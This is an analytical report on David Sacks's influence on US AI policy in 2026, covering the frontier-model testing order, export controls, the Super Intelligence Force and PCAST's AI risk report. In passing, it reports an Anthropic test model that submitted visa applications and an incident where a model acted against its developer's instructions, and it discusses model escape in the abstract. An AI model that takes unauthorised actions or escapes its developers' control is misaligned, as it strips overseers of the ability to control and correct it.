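Sacks could still put crypto on the agenda, because the council may advise on technology and innovation policy in general. One suitable subject would be whether quantum computers could eventually break the digital signatures that protect bitcoin. That question is more scientific than most disputes over crypto rules, and the answer would matter to the Treasury because Trump justified the reserve partly by saying that bitcoin "has never been hacked".

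Neither co-chair mentioned crypto in the statements about the council that AIP quoted in March. Kratsios spoke of emerging technologies and American workers, while Sacks spoke of AI and "other cutting-edge technologies". Those phrases could include crypto, but Sacks did not name it even though he had been crypto czar until that week. The AI risk report that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned from the council in October does not list crypto among its three subjects either.

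The council's membership partly supports the claim of a wider role. Fred Ehrsam co-founded Coinbase, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm is one of the largest investors in crypto. Both backed the Clarity Act when the industry split over it in January 2026, according to FinTech Weekly. If Sacks asked the council for advice on crypto rules, experienced members could help write it, and their names would give it more weight than his opinion alone would have.

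But the council advises Trump, who already supports the bill. In September the bill lacked votes in the Senate, and Democrats who consider it too generous to the industry are unlikely to change their minds because two crypto investors recommend it. The council also cannot approve a stablecoin issuer, decide whether a token is a security or buy bitcoin for the reserve. Sacks could not do those things as czar either, but he chaired the group where the officials responsible for them met.

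## How much influence Sacks has had since March 2026

As co-chair, Sacks cannot order an agency to do anything, but he can call Trump, who has that authority. The test for this kind of influence, unlike the one for formal powers, is whether a decision changed after Sacks intervened and probably would not have changed otherwise.

The second half of the test is hard to apply. Trump agrees with Sacks about most AI regulation, so he may make a decision Sacks likes without being influenced by him. Sacks also helped write the administration's AI policy in 2025, and officials who still follow it are acting on advice he gave as czar. Most accounts of what he has done since March come from anonymous sources, some of whom were on the losing side of the argument.

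An executive order on frontier models comes closest to meeting the test. Trump postponed it in May 2026 and signed it in June with a shorter review period.

### Mythos and the plan to test frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

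On 17 April, about three weeks after Sacks stopped being czar, Bessent joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and was fighting the company in court at the time. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter "got elevated to Susie" so that she could hear Amodei out.

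At the end of April, the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, began working on an executive order with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. The office's lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft did not go through the usual review by other agencies, according to a Politico report relayed by TechCentral.ie in *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). But officials from several departments did negotiate over the wording, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). They disagreed about who should test the models, a job that both the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies wanted.

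They also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The draft that reached Trump was much milder, inviting but not requiring companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

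### The call on 21 May

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

The most detailed account comes from Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), in which a senior White House official and two other people, all anonymous, described a reversal by Sacks. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials believed he was generally happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns, including that the voluntary system might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling anyone,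 including his own staff, and "derailed it", the official said.

Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating and that reviews before release would slow them down in the race with China. Trump gave reporters a similar explanation that morning, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The senior official had a reason to make the call sound decisive, because a surprise call from a former colleague is a less embarrassing explanation for a cancelled ceremony than poor preparation. But two other people supported the main points, and another official later gave Politico a similar account, saying that Sacks had supported the group's work, "just thought better of it" and told Trump he was making a mistake, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret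 White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. The two officials' accounts may not be independent, since Politico named neither of them.

### Zuckerberg, Musk and the other explanations

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor credited them and Sacks with persuading the White House, and said the three had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that The Washington Post had also described last-minute calls from all three. The Standard's headline carried a denial from Musk.

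OpenAI and Anthropic favored the voluntary system, so the "industry concerns" that Sacks passed on came from only part of the industry. Zuckerberg and Musk run companies that compete with those two, so Trump could have discounted their objections as commercial. Sacks had no frontier lab of his own and had been included in the discussions of the text, which probably made his change of mind more persuasive than their objections.

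Four people gave Politico a more ordinary reason for the delay. They said several leading chief executives could not attend on short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all planning to send more junior people. If Trump wanted famous executives around him when he signed the order, he might have preferred to wait. That could explain the delay, but not why he criticized the order's contents.

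Axios also quoted a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". He may well have been unhappy with the order all along, but he presumably already held that view on Wednesday, when the White House sent out the invitations. Either someone changed his mind overnight or he had not paid close attention to the draft until then. In the second case, whoever drew his attention to it would still have played a large role.

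Trump would therefore probably have signed that day if Sacks had not intervened, though Zuckerberg's call might have been enough to stop him. Sacks prevailed over a group of senior officials and a considerable part of Trump's movement. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% wanted the government to test models before release.

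PCAST has no role in the decision in any of these accounts. Sacks and Zuckerberg both sit on the council, but they spoke to Trump as individuals.

### What changed between the May draft and the June order

Wiles took charge of a group, including Bessent and Cairncross, that wanted to revive the order, according to aides quoted in *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. On 1 June, White House staff discussed the text with Trump and Sacks. Trump signed it the next day, 12 days after the postponement.

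A leaked copy of the May draft makes it possible to compare the two versions.

| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized by this part of the order | The same clause |
| Government access to a model | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Deciding which models count | The National Security Agency leads, using classified tests | The agency's director decides, after consulting other officials |
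| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |

CSIS judged the two versions largely similar apart from the shorter period. The claim that Sacks secured the shorter period comes from Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source. That source credited him with the 30-day window, a voluntary framework, a limit to advanced models and, together with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the clause on licensing.

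Only the 30-day window was new in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted the licensing clause from the leaked draft a week before Trump signed the order, and its wording is identical in the final text. The May draft was also voluntary and limited to frontier models. The source may have given Sacks too much credit, or Sacks may have won those points earlier, since he took part in the review before 21 May. He may also have defended them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the May draft did not go far enough, and the Axios source said that some people had pushed to make the framework mandatory. If Sacks stopped them, a comparison of the drafts would not show it.

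It is more plausible that Sacks helped shorten the window. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90. They had not succeeded by the day of the cancelled ceremony, but the window was later cut to 30 days. CSIS thought this was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others more sympathetic to the industry, which is consistent with Sacks having argued for the industry's side.

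The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. News reports described the 90 days in the May draft as a period before public release. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days before a company releases its model to "trusted partners", a limited release that is expected to come before a general one, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden. If the reports were right, the public could have had a model finished on 1 September by 30 November at the latest under the draft. Under the signed order, the partners could have it by 1 October, but the public would have to wait until the company was ready for a wider release.

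The change could have mattered even though companies can refuse to take part under either version. A senior official told Politico that all of the companies had agreed to follow the May version, in which case ninety days would have been a real delay for them. But most of the large developers were already letting a Commerce Department center test their models before release, and CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice.

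Sacks was pleased with the result. In a post on X the day Trump signed the order, he dismissed the worry that it could become "an 'FDA for AI'" and wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This overstates the clause, which provides only that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. An agency can still use powers it has under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

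### The export controls of 12 June

Export controls let the Commerce Department require companies to get a license before supplying certain technology to foreign customers. On 12 June 2026 the department applied them to Anthropic in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Anthropic then withdrew its Fable and Mythos models. Axios wrote that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

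The June controls were a much stronger version of what the White House had already been doing. In May, Kahn cited press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, although it had not applied the same scrutiny to an OpenAI model that was almost as capable.

This looked like a bad outcome for Sacks. Just before the cancelled signing, he had begun to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, and by mid-June a company needed the government's permission to offer its best models.

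But none of the accounts of the decision describes Sacks trying to prevent it. He may not have known in time, or he may not have objected strongly to a measure that hurt Anthropic, a company he had criticized for months. The controls are therefore not an example of Trump rejecting his advice, but they do show that the administration could make one of its most important AI decisions of the year without a visible role for him. That would have been harder to imagine in 2025, when he was the official responsible for AI.

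Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar at the libertarian R Street Institute who shares some of Sacks's dislike of regulation, saw the controls as a sign of a "vibe shift" in the administration, and said its priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). By the end of the month, some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

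Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on 26 May. They argued that opponents of the order were defeating themselves, because without settled rules the government would still demand access to models, but case by case and under political pressure. The prediction held up well, although Trump had signed an order by then. The Commerce Department still acted outside the voluntary process that the order set up.

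Sacks also had less success with state regulation. In May, Semafor reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek state AI laws. This seemed to conflict with Trump's December 2025 order threatening states over their AI laws, and with the single national standard that Sacks had promoted as czar.

### Trump's language in September

In September 2026 Trump began to sound much like Sacks, after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warnings had spread quickly in Washington. The hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an organized "doomer" campaign. Three days later, on 14 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia paused an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". *The All-In-ification of Trump's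 AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) cites this sequence as a sign of how close the president and the podcast had become.

The timing is consistent with Sacks having influenced Trump, but the evidence is weaker than it is for May. No one has reported a conversation in which Sacks persuaded Trump to use this language, and no particular decision changed. Trump had also already made the argument about China in May, when he postponed the order. Hallas reported that Sacks agreed with the president two days after the "hoax" remark, so Sacks was following Trump on that word at least.

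On 22 September Trump again defended a hands-off policy and dismissed predictions of doom, according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Gold noted that the administration often argued that the leading labs could police themselves, and Sacks took the same position in his interview with CBS News that month. Their positions probably matched because Sacks had helped build the policy around these arguments in 2025 and Trump still believed them. If so, this influence came from Sacks's time in the White House.

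Meanwhile, Trump's officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). This suggests that Sacks did not control the policy, since they would have had little to plan if he had. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) was already describing a split in the team at the start of September.

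One idea in circulation was a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body that would oversee the most advanced AI companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that two people had seen the draft. Sacks attacked the same idea on his podcast in August. The timing alone is not enough to treat this as a repeat of May and credit him with stalling the order, because executive orders stall for many reasons.

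On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. He may have wanted to calm the public without changing the policy, which was how Gold had interpreted his promise of an adviser two weeks earlier. That explains the decision better than the idea that he had simply adopted Sacks's view that the public was panicking, since he would then have had no need for a new task force. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's first job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

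Trump's choice of task force leader was not a clear victory for Sacks. Chamath Palihapitiya, who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks, had been mentioned as a possible choice for the new adviser's job. Trump gave the task force to Jay Clayton, who came from the national security side of the government.

### Who took over the czar's work

After March, several people split the work Sacks had done as czar. In its June profile of the White House's AI team, Axios described Baasch as the person "carrying the torch" for Sacks and for Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser who was about to leave. Baasch had worked with both men on persuading Congress to override state AI laws. He was also Sacks's ally inside the White House during the negotiations over the June order.

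Cabinet members took over much of the contact with the companies. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent had been alarmed by Mythos from the beginning and thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it went to Bessent, although he had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Lutnick became more important through the export controls and was soon discussing access to American models with other governments at the G7 summit.

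Wiles coordinated them. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published in November, she had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the past eight months. That period began about when Sacks stepped down, which would make her his successor in practice, though never in title. But Axios reported in June that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, so her role probably grew over the summer, and The Information may have dated its start a little early. By June, the signed order already gave her a part in designating the models it covered. CSIS thought this put political judgment ahead of technical expertise.

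Sacks and Wiles had been on opposite sides in May, but their positions partly overlapped. She had publicly rejected Hassett's licensing idea and favored a voluntary framework, but one official told Politico that she was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road" about the dangers.

This arrangement lasted until the midterm elections. Days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump announced that Wiles would move to his political operation and that Stephen Miller would replace her as chief of staff from 9 November (Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Cairncross left the same month. Miller pushed him out after a series of technology outages, according to Porter (2026), in *Stephen Miller’s Role in Official’s Sudden WH Exit Exposed*.

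Clayton gained the most from these departures. By late November he was director of national intelligence, head of the AI task force and acting national cyber director. A former official said the changes could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity decisions (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). A senior administration official said Clayton intended to hold the cyber post only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom Trump was expected to nominate.

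Clayton is the closest to a new czar, and he has a large department of his own, which Sacks never had. The effect of the changes on Sacks is uncertain. The official who had led the effort to revive the testing order has left the White House, but an intelligence chief now coordinates AI policy, and little is publicly known about how well Sacks works with Clayton or Miller.

### The rival assessments

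CSIS read the June order as proof that "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". Its argument is one of the few that do not depend on anonymous sources, because anyone can compare the signed order with the leaked draft. But CSIS wrote about a group, the president's advisers and technology executives with "astonishing sway", and did not single out Sacks. Its assessment also did not cover the export controls.

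Axios has published evidence for both sides. In early June it reported that Sacks was still influential from outside the White House. Two weeks later its profile described him as stepping back while influence shifted to a wider group of officials. In September Basu called him "a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president". The first report and much of the second relied heavily on unnamed sources. Basu's description was mostly his own judgment, though a White House spokesperson, Kush Desai, confirmed on the record that Trump "maintains an open line of communication with tech leaders". Desai was defending Trump's habit of listening to such people in general and did not comment on how much influence Sacks has.

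These assessments can be reconciled. Sacks may need only one conversation with the president to stop an executive order, but running a policy takes the daily work with agencies, companies and Congress that he gave up in March. His clearest success since then was a delay, followed by a change to one number. He has had much less success with what he wanted the government to create, above all a federal law to replace the states' AI rules.

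He has also tried to influence who sits in Congress. Basu reported that Sacks had given his blessing to a midterm campaign operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation. The Republicans' losses do not show how well it worked, because voters had many other reasons for their choices, but the losses are likely to make it harder to pass the kind of law he wants.

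In the one case where Sacks probably changed a decision, he did it with a private phone call that he could have made without a seat on the council. The title may help him stay in Trump's circle, and journalists use it to identify him, as when Basu wrote that he was shaping AI policy "as co-chair of the president's science council".

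## Who sits on the council and what it has been asked to do

Sacks could call Trump about an executive order without involving the council, but a council report needs its members' agreement. The council's most important known assignment is a report on AI risk, which the White House's AI task force commissioned in October 2026.

### The first 13 members

Seven of the 13 members Trump appointed in March 2026 made their careers at large computing and internet companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and the heads of two rival chipmakers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Three more are investors or entrepreneurs, among them Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks. Two run start-ups developing nuclear fission and fusion reactors. John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the only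 university scientist.

Taylor reported for the American Institute of Physics that eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists. Of the other seven, two were chief executives and five ran research or technology at their companies. Taylor found a similar mix under the four other presidents since 1993. Almost all of the current members, by contrast, are or have been chief executives. For example, Nvidia's member on Biden's council was its chief scientist, Bill Dally, and its member now is Huang, its chief executive.

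The balance could still shift, because the council has room for nine more people and the White House said in March that it would appoint more members "in the near future". Six of the first seven members of the first-term council also worked for companies, AIP reported in 2019, but OSTP promised to add several academics and did. At least seven of the eight people who joined later must have been university scientists, since the council ended up with eight university scientists in total. This time the White House does not appear to have named anyone since March.

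### The dispute over the roster

Scientists' organizations and science journalists immediately criticized the appointments. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher. *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of societies for the behavioral and brain sciences, counted two women and four people with doctorates. It also reported fear among scientists that the council would put technology companies' interests ahead of science. The journal Science noted that several members were among Trump's biggest supporters in the industry, according to an excerpt in SEJ's *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*.

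The White House had promised a broader council in its *Fact Sheet* (2025), which said that the council would represent leading scientists and technologists "from industry, academia, and government". AERA, an association of education researchers, pointed out that the founding order also calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise" in science, technology, education and innovation. Nobody on the list is known mainly for work in education.

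The members' defenders can answer that these people build the technologies the president needs advice on. Brin, Huang and Su also belong to the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis has a Nobel Prize, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) was therefore a little harsh to describe an "almost complete absence of scientists".

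The number of professors on the council is also a poor measure of its expertise for a study of AI. Companies train nearly all of the most capable models and never share much of what they know about how those models fail. A chief executive can get access inside a company that an outside academic cannot.

But the defense is stronger for the council's earlier industry members than for the current ones. A head of research usually knows more than a chief executive about how a model behaves, and has less to lose if new rules cut into sales. The council also has no specialist in AI safety and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies most often at the center of the debate about AI risk.

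The council is well equipped to advise on chips, data centers and the electricity they use, but it is much weaker in biology. The closest experience its members have is Friedberg's work in agricultural technology and Fred Ehrsam's neurotechnology start-up, and neither obviously prepares them to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The council would have to get that expertise from outside or from new members.

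### Its agenda and public record

When it announced the members, the White House said the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for "the American workforce" (quoted in MLex's *Trump announces members of Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). Kratsios repeated this in his own post, which also mentioned keeping the United States in the lead. Sacks did not mention workers, writing that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other technologies.

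The two descriptions are compatible, but they would lead to different studies. If the council focused on workers, it might ask which jobs AI is likely to replace and whether retraining helps, and it would need labor economists to answer. A focus on winning would lead it to study chips, energy and exports, which its current members know well. Neither co-chair mentioned the risks of AI.

Eight months later, there is no public sign of a finished study on either theme. The council was due to meet on Friday 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, and according to the announcement, it would advise the new AI task force. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that an Energy Department spokesperson confirmed the administration had canceled the meeting. The department's website briefly gave 13 November as the new date, but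 the department retracted it by email.

The White House gave no reason for canceling the meeting, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026). Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, partly because investors expected a Democratic Congress to slow the industry down. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the decision to the election results. A meeting of billionaires about AI would have been awkward that week, since many voters had just backed candidates who wanted tougher rules. But chief executives are also hard to assemble, as the canceled signing ceremony in May had shown. The short-lived second date suggests that somebody at the Energy Department first thought the meeting had only been postponed.

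As of early December 2026, web searches had found no Federal Register notices of council meetings in 2026, no later appointments and no new date to replace 6 November. This is weak evidence that the council has been idle, because the same searches did not find the notice for the November meeting either, although reporters had evidently seen an announcement. The council may also have formed working groups, which can meet in private.

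Biden's council started faster once it had members. He took eight months to name them, but the Federal Register carried a notice of an open online meeting in September 2021, the same month he did so. By August 2022 the council had sent Biden a letter on how to spend new money for semiconductor research, according to PCAST's archived list of its work. Trump's members have had slightly less time than Biden's had before that letter, so the lack of a report is less striking than the lack of a public meeting.

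### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the task force that would give the council its assignment. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a senior partner at Andreessen's investment firm. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders can still use the powers of their own agencies.

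Sacks is also a member of the task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, listed "former AI czar David Sacks" alongside the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. Apart from his seat on the council, this is his first known formal role in AI policy since he stopped being czar. He now belongs to the body that asked for the risk report and co-chairs the council that will write it. He may therefore have helped choose the report's questions, although no published account of the meeting identifies who proposed the study.

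The task force must produce its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Gold counted its 120 days from the adoption of its charter, so they end on 12 February 2027. By 5 December, 51 days had passed.

Much of its work concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that Trump made in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", though no court would enforce it.

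The leaders divided up the work in October. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord. Clayton has held both jobs since Cairncross left. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and "jailbreaks" (ways users get around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

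That same week, the task force's leaders warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. But Stan, citing a Bloomberg report based on a White House account, wrote that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the task force to let industry lead.

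On 3 December the task force met executives from the six companies to set safety deadlines under the accord, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The government is therefore deciding some of what it expects from the companies while the council is still supposed to be studying the risks. The council will find it harder to change the deadlines if they are in place before it reports.

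### The commissioned report on AI risk

The task force gave the council three areas to evaluate.

Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure covers the danger that AI will help attackers break into systems such as power grids, hospitals and banks. The same AI models can help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, so a useful report would have to address who should get access to a powerful model and how early.

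"Biosecurity and dual-use applications" concerns tools that can do both good and harm. A model that helps a researcher design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The government can reduce that risk by restricting what models will answer, or by controlling the materials a person would need to act on the answer.

"Model control and accountability" is the broadest of the three. Control presumably includes whether developers can stop a model from acting against their instructions, as OpenAI failed to do in July's Hugging Face incident. Accountability could mean almost anything from lawsuits to government inspections.

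The report has no publicly named authors, and the task force does not appear to have set the council a separate deadline. In practice, the report must arrive before 12 February for the task force to use it. With the usual 15 days' notice, the government would have to announce a meeting on the last possible day by 28 January. The report would need to arrive earlier to give the task force time to read it.

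The only public sign of how the work is going is a canceled meeting, which is discouraging. The council could still finish a short report on time if a working group has been drafting since October, but it seems unlikely to complete a thorough study of three large subjects in the ten remaining weeks.

### How a co-chair could shape the report

The council last wrote a major report on AI under Biden, and its records show where a co-chair has influence. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), a slide presentation about that report, lists ten working group members, including the mathematician Terence Tao, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables, a cybersecurity executive at Google. Outside experts came from the National Security Council, a federal committee on AI and the BBC. The working group brought the report to a public meeting for approval. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024),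 the three co-chairs opened the meeting and one of them, the president's science adviser, introduced the session on the report.

That study was about using AI to speed up scientific research, a less contentious subject than risk. But the steps would be much the same now, and Sacks could influence most of them.

He could begin with the wording of the questions. If the working group on model control asks how courts can hold a developer responsible after a model escapes, it will study insurance, how to preserve evidence and how to calculate damages. If it asks instead how the government could learn of an escape before anyone is hurt, it will study reporting deadlines and inspections. Both questions fit under "model control and accountability", but only the first leads naturally to Sacks's preference for liability over regulation.

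The choice of drafters could matter even more, because later readers can object to a sentence but tend to accept a draft's structure and seldom notice what it leaves out. Sacks and Kratsios can suggest who joins a working group, and Andreessen would probably write a different first draft from Martinis. Busy chief executives are unlikely to write much themselves, and the council has few staff, so employees of OSTP, contractors or people lent by the members' companies might do most of the drafting.

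A co-chair can also influence what evidence the council considers. Sacks, who has questioned METR's independence, could discourage the council from inviting its researchers. He could also argue for a high standard of proof. The July incident will look minor if the report counts only harm that has already happened, but the case for concern becomes much stronger if the report also counts what models do in tests.

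The government's own evidence may be hard to obtain. The obvious source is the Commerce Department's small testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The administration also recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the change has raised concerns about the center's independence. The co-chairs can request the center's findings for the council, but the public may be unable to check whether the council saw them all.

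If Sacks disliked a draft of the report, he could also delay it by asking for more work until the task force had finished. This would be hard to tell apart from ordinary delay, and the November cancellation alone is not evidence that he has done it.

### Who could resist him

Kratsios is Sacks's equal on the council and has more staff, so Sacks needs him to at least go along. They rarely disagree on AI regulation. Friction is more likely to arise because Kratsios works for an administration that has now signed an accord and told companies to report incidents. He would find it difficult to sign advice that treated those steps as an overreaction, even if Sacks wanted to sign it.

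Several members' interests differ from one another's and sometimes from Sacks's. Huang and Su sell chips to nearly every AI company and gain when all of them grow. Zuckerberg's company develops frontier models, so mandatory testing would apply to it. Brin is a large shareholder in Google's parent company, whose AI chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed the kind of industry-run regulator that Sacks has called a Trojan horse. If Brin supported Hassabis's idea on the council, Sacks would find it hard to dismiss Brin as a doomer or an outsider.

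The members from nuclear energy know more than the others about working under a licensing system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a reactor application from Jacob DeWitte's company, Oklo, in 2022, which may make him sympathetic to Sacks's warnings about queues. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, might draw a different lesson from the commission's 2023 decision to regulate fusion much more lightly than conventional reactors because its dangers are smaller. That precedent for fitting the rules to the risk could support strict treatment of a few very capable AI models as easily as light treatment of the rest.

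Rival interests among members do not guarantee a balanced report. Zuckerberg and Huang compete for influence and money in different markets, but both could lose from rules that slow AI development, and even companies that disagree on most issues may all oppose having a regulator. The more important absences from the council are people who would gain from stricter rules or who study AI failures for a living.

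Ethics rules might also keep some members from helping to draft the report. Zuckerberg, Huang and the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison own billions of dollars of stock in companies it could affect. If they are special government employees, they would probably need waivers to work on recommendations aimed specifically at AI developers or chipmakers.

The task force's terms also limit Sacks. The commission names biosecurity and model control, so the council cannot easily leave them out, and a report that said little about either would be an obvious failure. Clayton's group also writes its own report and can ignore the council's. It has access to intelligence about foreign hackers and to the companies' incident reports, so it does not depend on the council for facts. But if Sacks lost an argument on the council, he could make it again as a member of the task force.

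### What would show his influence

The recommendations will be the best evidence, but some of them would say more about Sacks than others.

| If the report recommends | It would suggest |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Sacks lost the main argument |
| A legal duty to report incidents | He lost ground, but less, because the task force already wants reports |
| An industry-run regulator | He lost on an idea he has attacked by name |
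| Voluntary tests and independent audits | Very little, because both he and the accord support them |
| Liability as the main safeguard | His views prevailed, especially if the report also rejects new rules |
| Checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | Very little, because the 2025 AI plan he signed already favored such checks |
| Protection for open models | His views prevailed, or those of members who agree with him |

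Mandatory testing is the clearest test because it would give the government the power that Sacks most wants to deny it. Incident reporting is a less clear test because a company can report an accident without waiting for permission to release anything. Sacks could therefore accept a reporting duty and still claim that he had prevented a licensing system. But a duty to tell the government within three days, with fines for failing to report, goes well beyond asking companies to share what they learn.

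The biosecurity chapter may well contain the toughest recommendations. Sacks can support strict rules there without giving up anything he has argued for, because checks on DNA orders put most of the burden on the companies that sell genetic material, not on AI developers.

A report that recommended only voluntary measures would fit Sacks's views but would not prove that he had shaped it. Trump opposes heavy regulation, Kratsios largely agrees, and most members work in or invest in the technology industry, so the council might well have reached the same conclusions under another co-chair. A recommendation for mandatory testing would be more informative because the council would have made it despite all of these influences.

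The council's records could help distinguish his influence from the other members'. Minutes might show him changing the questions or removing a working group's recommendation, and an early draft would show more. The list of experts would show whether the council had heard from METR, Anthropic and biologists, or mainly from people who already shared his view. He may also say on *All-In* what he thinks of the result.
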